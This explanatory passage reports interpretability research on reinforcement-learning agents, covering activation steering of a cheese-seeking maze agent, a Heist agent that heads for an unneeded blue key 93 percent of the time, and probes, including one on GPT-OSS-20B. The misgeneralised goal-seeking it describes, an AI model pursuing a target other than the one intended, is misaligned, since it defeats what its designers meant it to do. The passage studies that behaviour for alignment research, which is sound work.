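Those 11 percent show that the channels carry some information besides the cheese's location. In a broader test over every square of 30 mazes, activations from mazes with the cheese in random places changed action probabilities by an average of 1.26 percent, compared with 0.88 percent for activations from mazes with the cheese in the same place. This difference was also smaller than the team had expected. For 11 other randomly chosen channels, the figures were 0.54 and 0.60 percent.

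The most striking experiment changed a single one of the layer's 32,768 activations. Mini and colleagues set one number in a cheese-tracking channel to a high positive value, and the mouse often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. They measured the effect by the probability of the actions along the direct path to the target, using the geometric mean over its $t$ steps:

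$$P = \left(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\right)^{1/t}$$

In 13-by-13 mazes, editing one channel gave an average $P$ of 0.647, and editing all 11 gave 0.695. $P$ is a probability per step, not a success rate. At 0.647 per step, the mouse would walk a ten-step path without a detour only about 1.3 percent of the time, though it could still arrive by a less direct path. Moving the actual cheese worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese. Targets far from the route to the corner were harder to reach.

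The team also recorded the network's activations with and without cheese in a maze, then subtracted the difference as the mouse moved. In 100 mazes, this made the mouse much less likely to turn toward the cheese, and it often behaved as if the cheese were hidden. Adding the difference a second time had no effect. They computed a similar difference for the corner. Adding it drew the mouse to the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the mouse away. They have therefore found part of the mechanism that sends the mouse to the cheese, but know much less about what sends it to the corner.

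### An agent that collects useless keys

*How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis from the University of Cape Town, extends this work to Procgen's Heist. On ordinary levels the agent has to collect blue, green and red keys, in that order, to unlock the way to the gem. In a cross-shaped test maze with no locks and a key or the gem in each arm, the agent could have gone straight to the gem, but it went to the blue key first 93 percent of the time.

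The maze without locks is the only level that shows the agent going for keys it does not need. On ordinary levels, even an agent whose goal is the gem has to find the blue key first, so a strong internal response to that key would not be evidence of a wrong goal.

In this network, the same channels respond to all the keys and the gem, at different strengths, whereas the maze network has separate channels for its different targets. Adding 4.8 to every activation in the last convolutional layer made the agent go to the green key first in 94 percent of trials. Subtracting 5.8 sent it to the red key in 52 percent. The agent could still navigate in all these trials, so the edits changed its target without destroying its skill.

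The thesis traces the effect to negative activations that cover the areas the agent has not yet visited and fade as it collects the objects there. When the researcher set these activations to zero in three arms of the cross, the agent always went to the fourth, whichever object was in each arm. The activations therefore seem to mark places to go rather than particular objects.

Some of these edits show more about what the network can do than about what it normally does. Many of the single-channel edits needed values far outside the usual range and, according to the thesis, may work through a different mechanism from the one that normally drives the agent's choices. Setting an activation to zero is better evidence because zero is a normal value. Most of the results also come from one network at one point in its training.

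The thesis also used *probes*, small models trained to read information from a network's activations. A probe on one layer was 99.3 percent accurate at identifying the object the agent had to collect next. But on ordinary levels, the keys still on the screen determine which object is next, so the probe might succeed even if the network only encoded the remaining keys and chose its path in some other way.

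The same problem arises in language models. Arghal and colleagues probed GPT-OSS-20B as it moved through their grids and recovered its distance from the goal with an average error of about three steps. A model trying to reach the goal would need this information, but it could also represent the distance without using it. To test whether the model uses it, researchers would have to change the represented distance and see whether the model moves differently.
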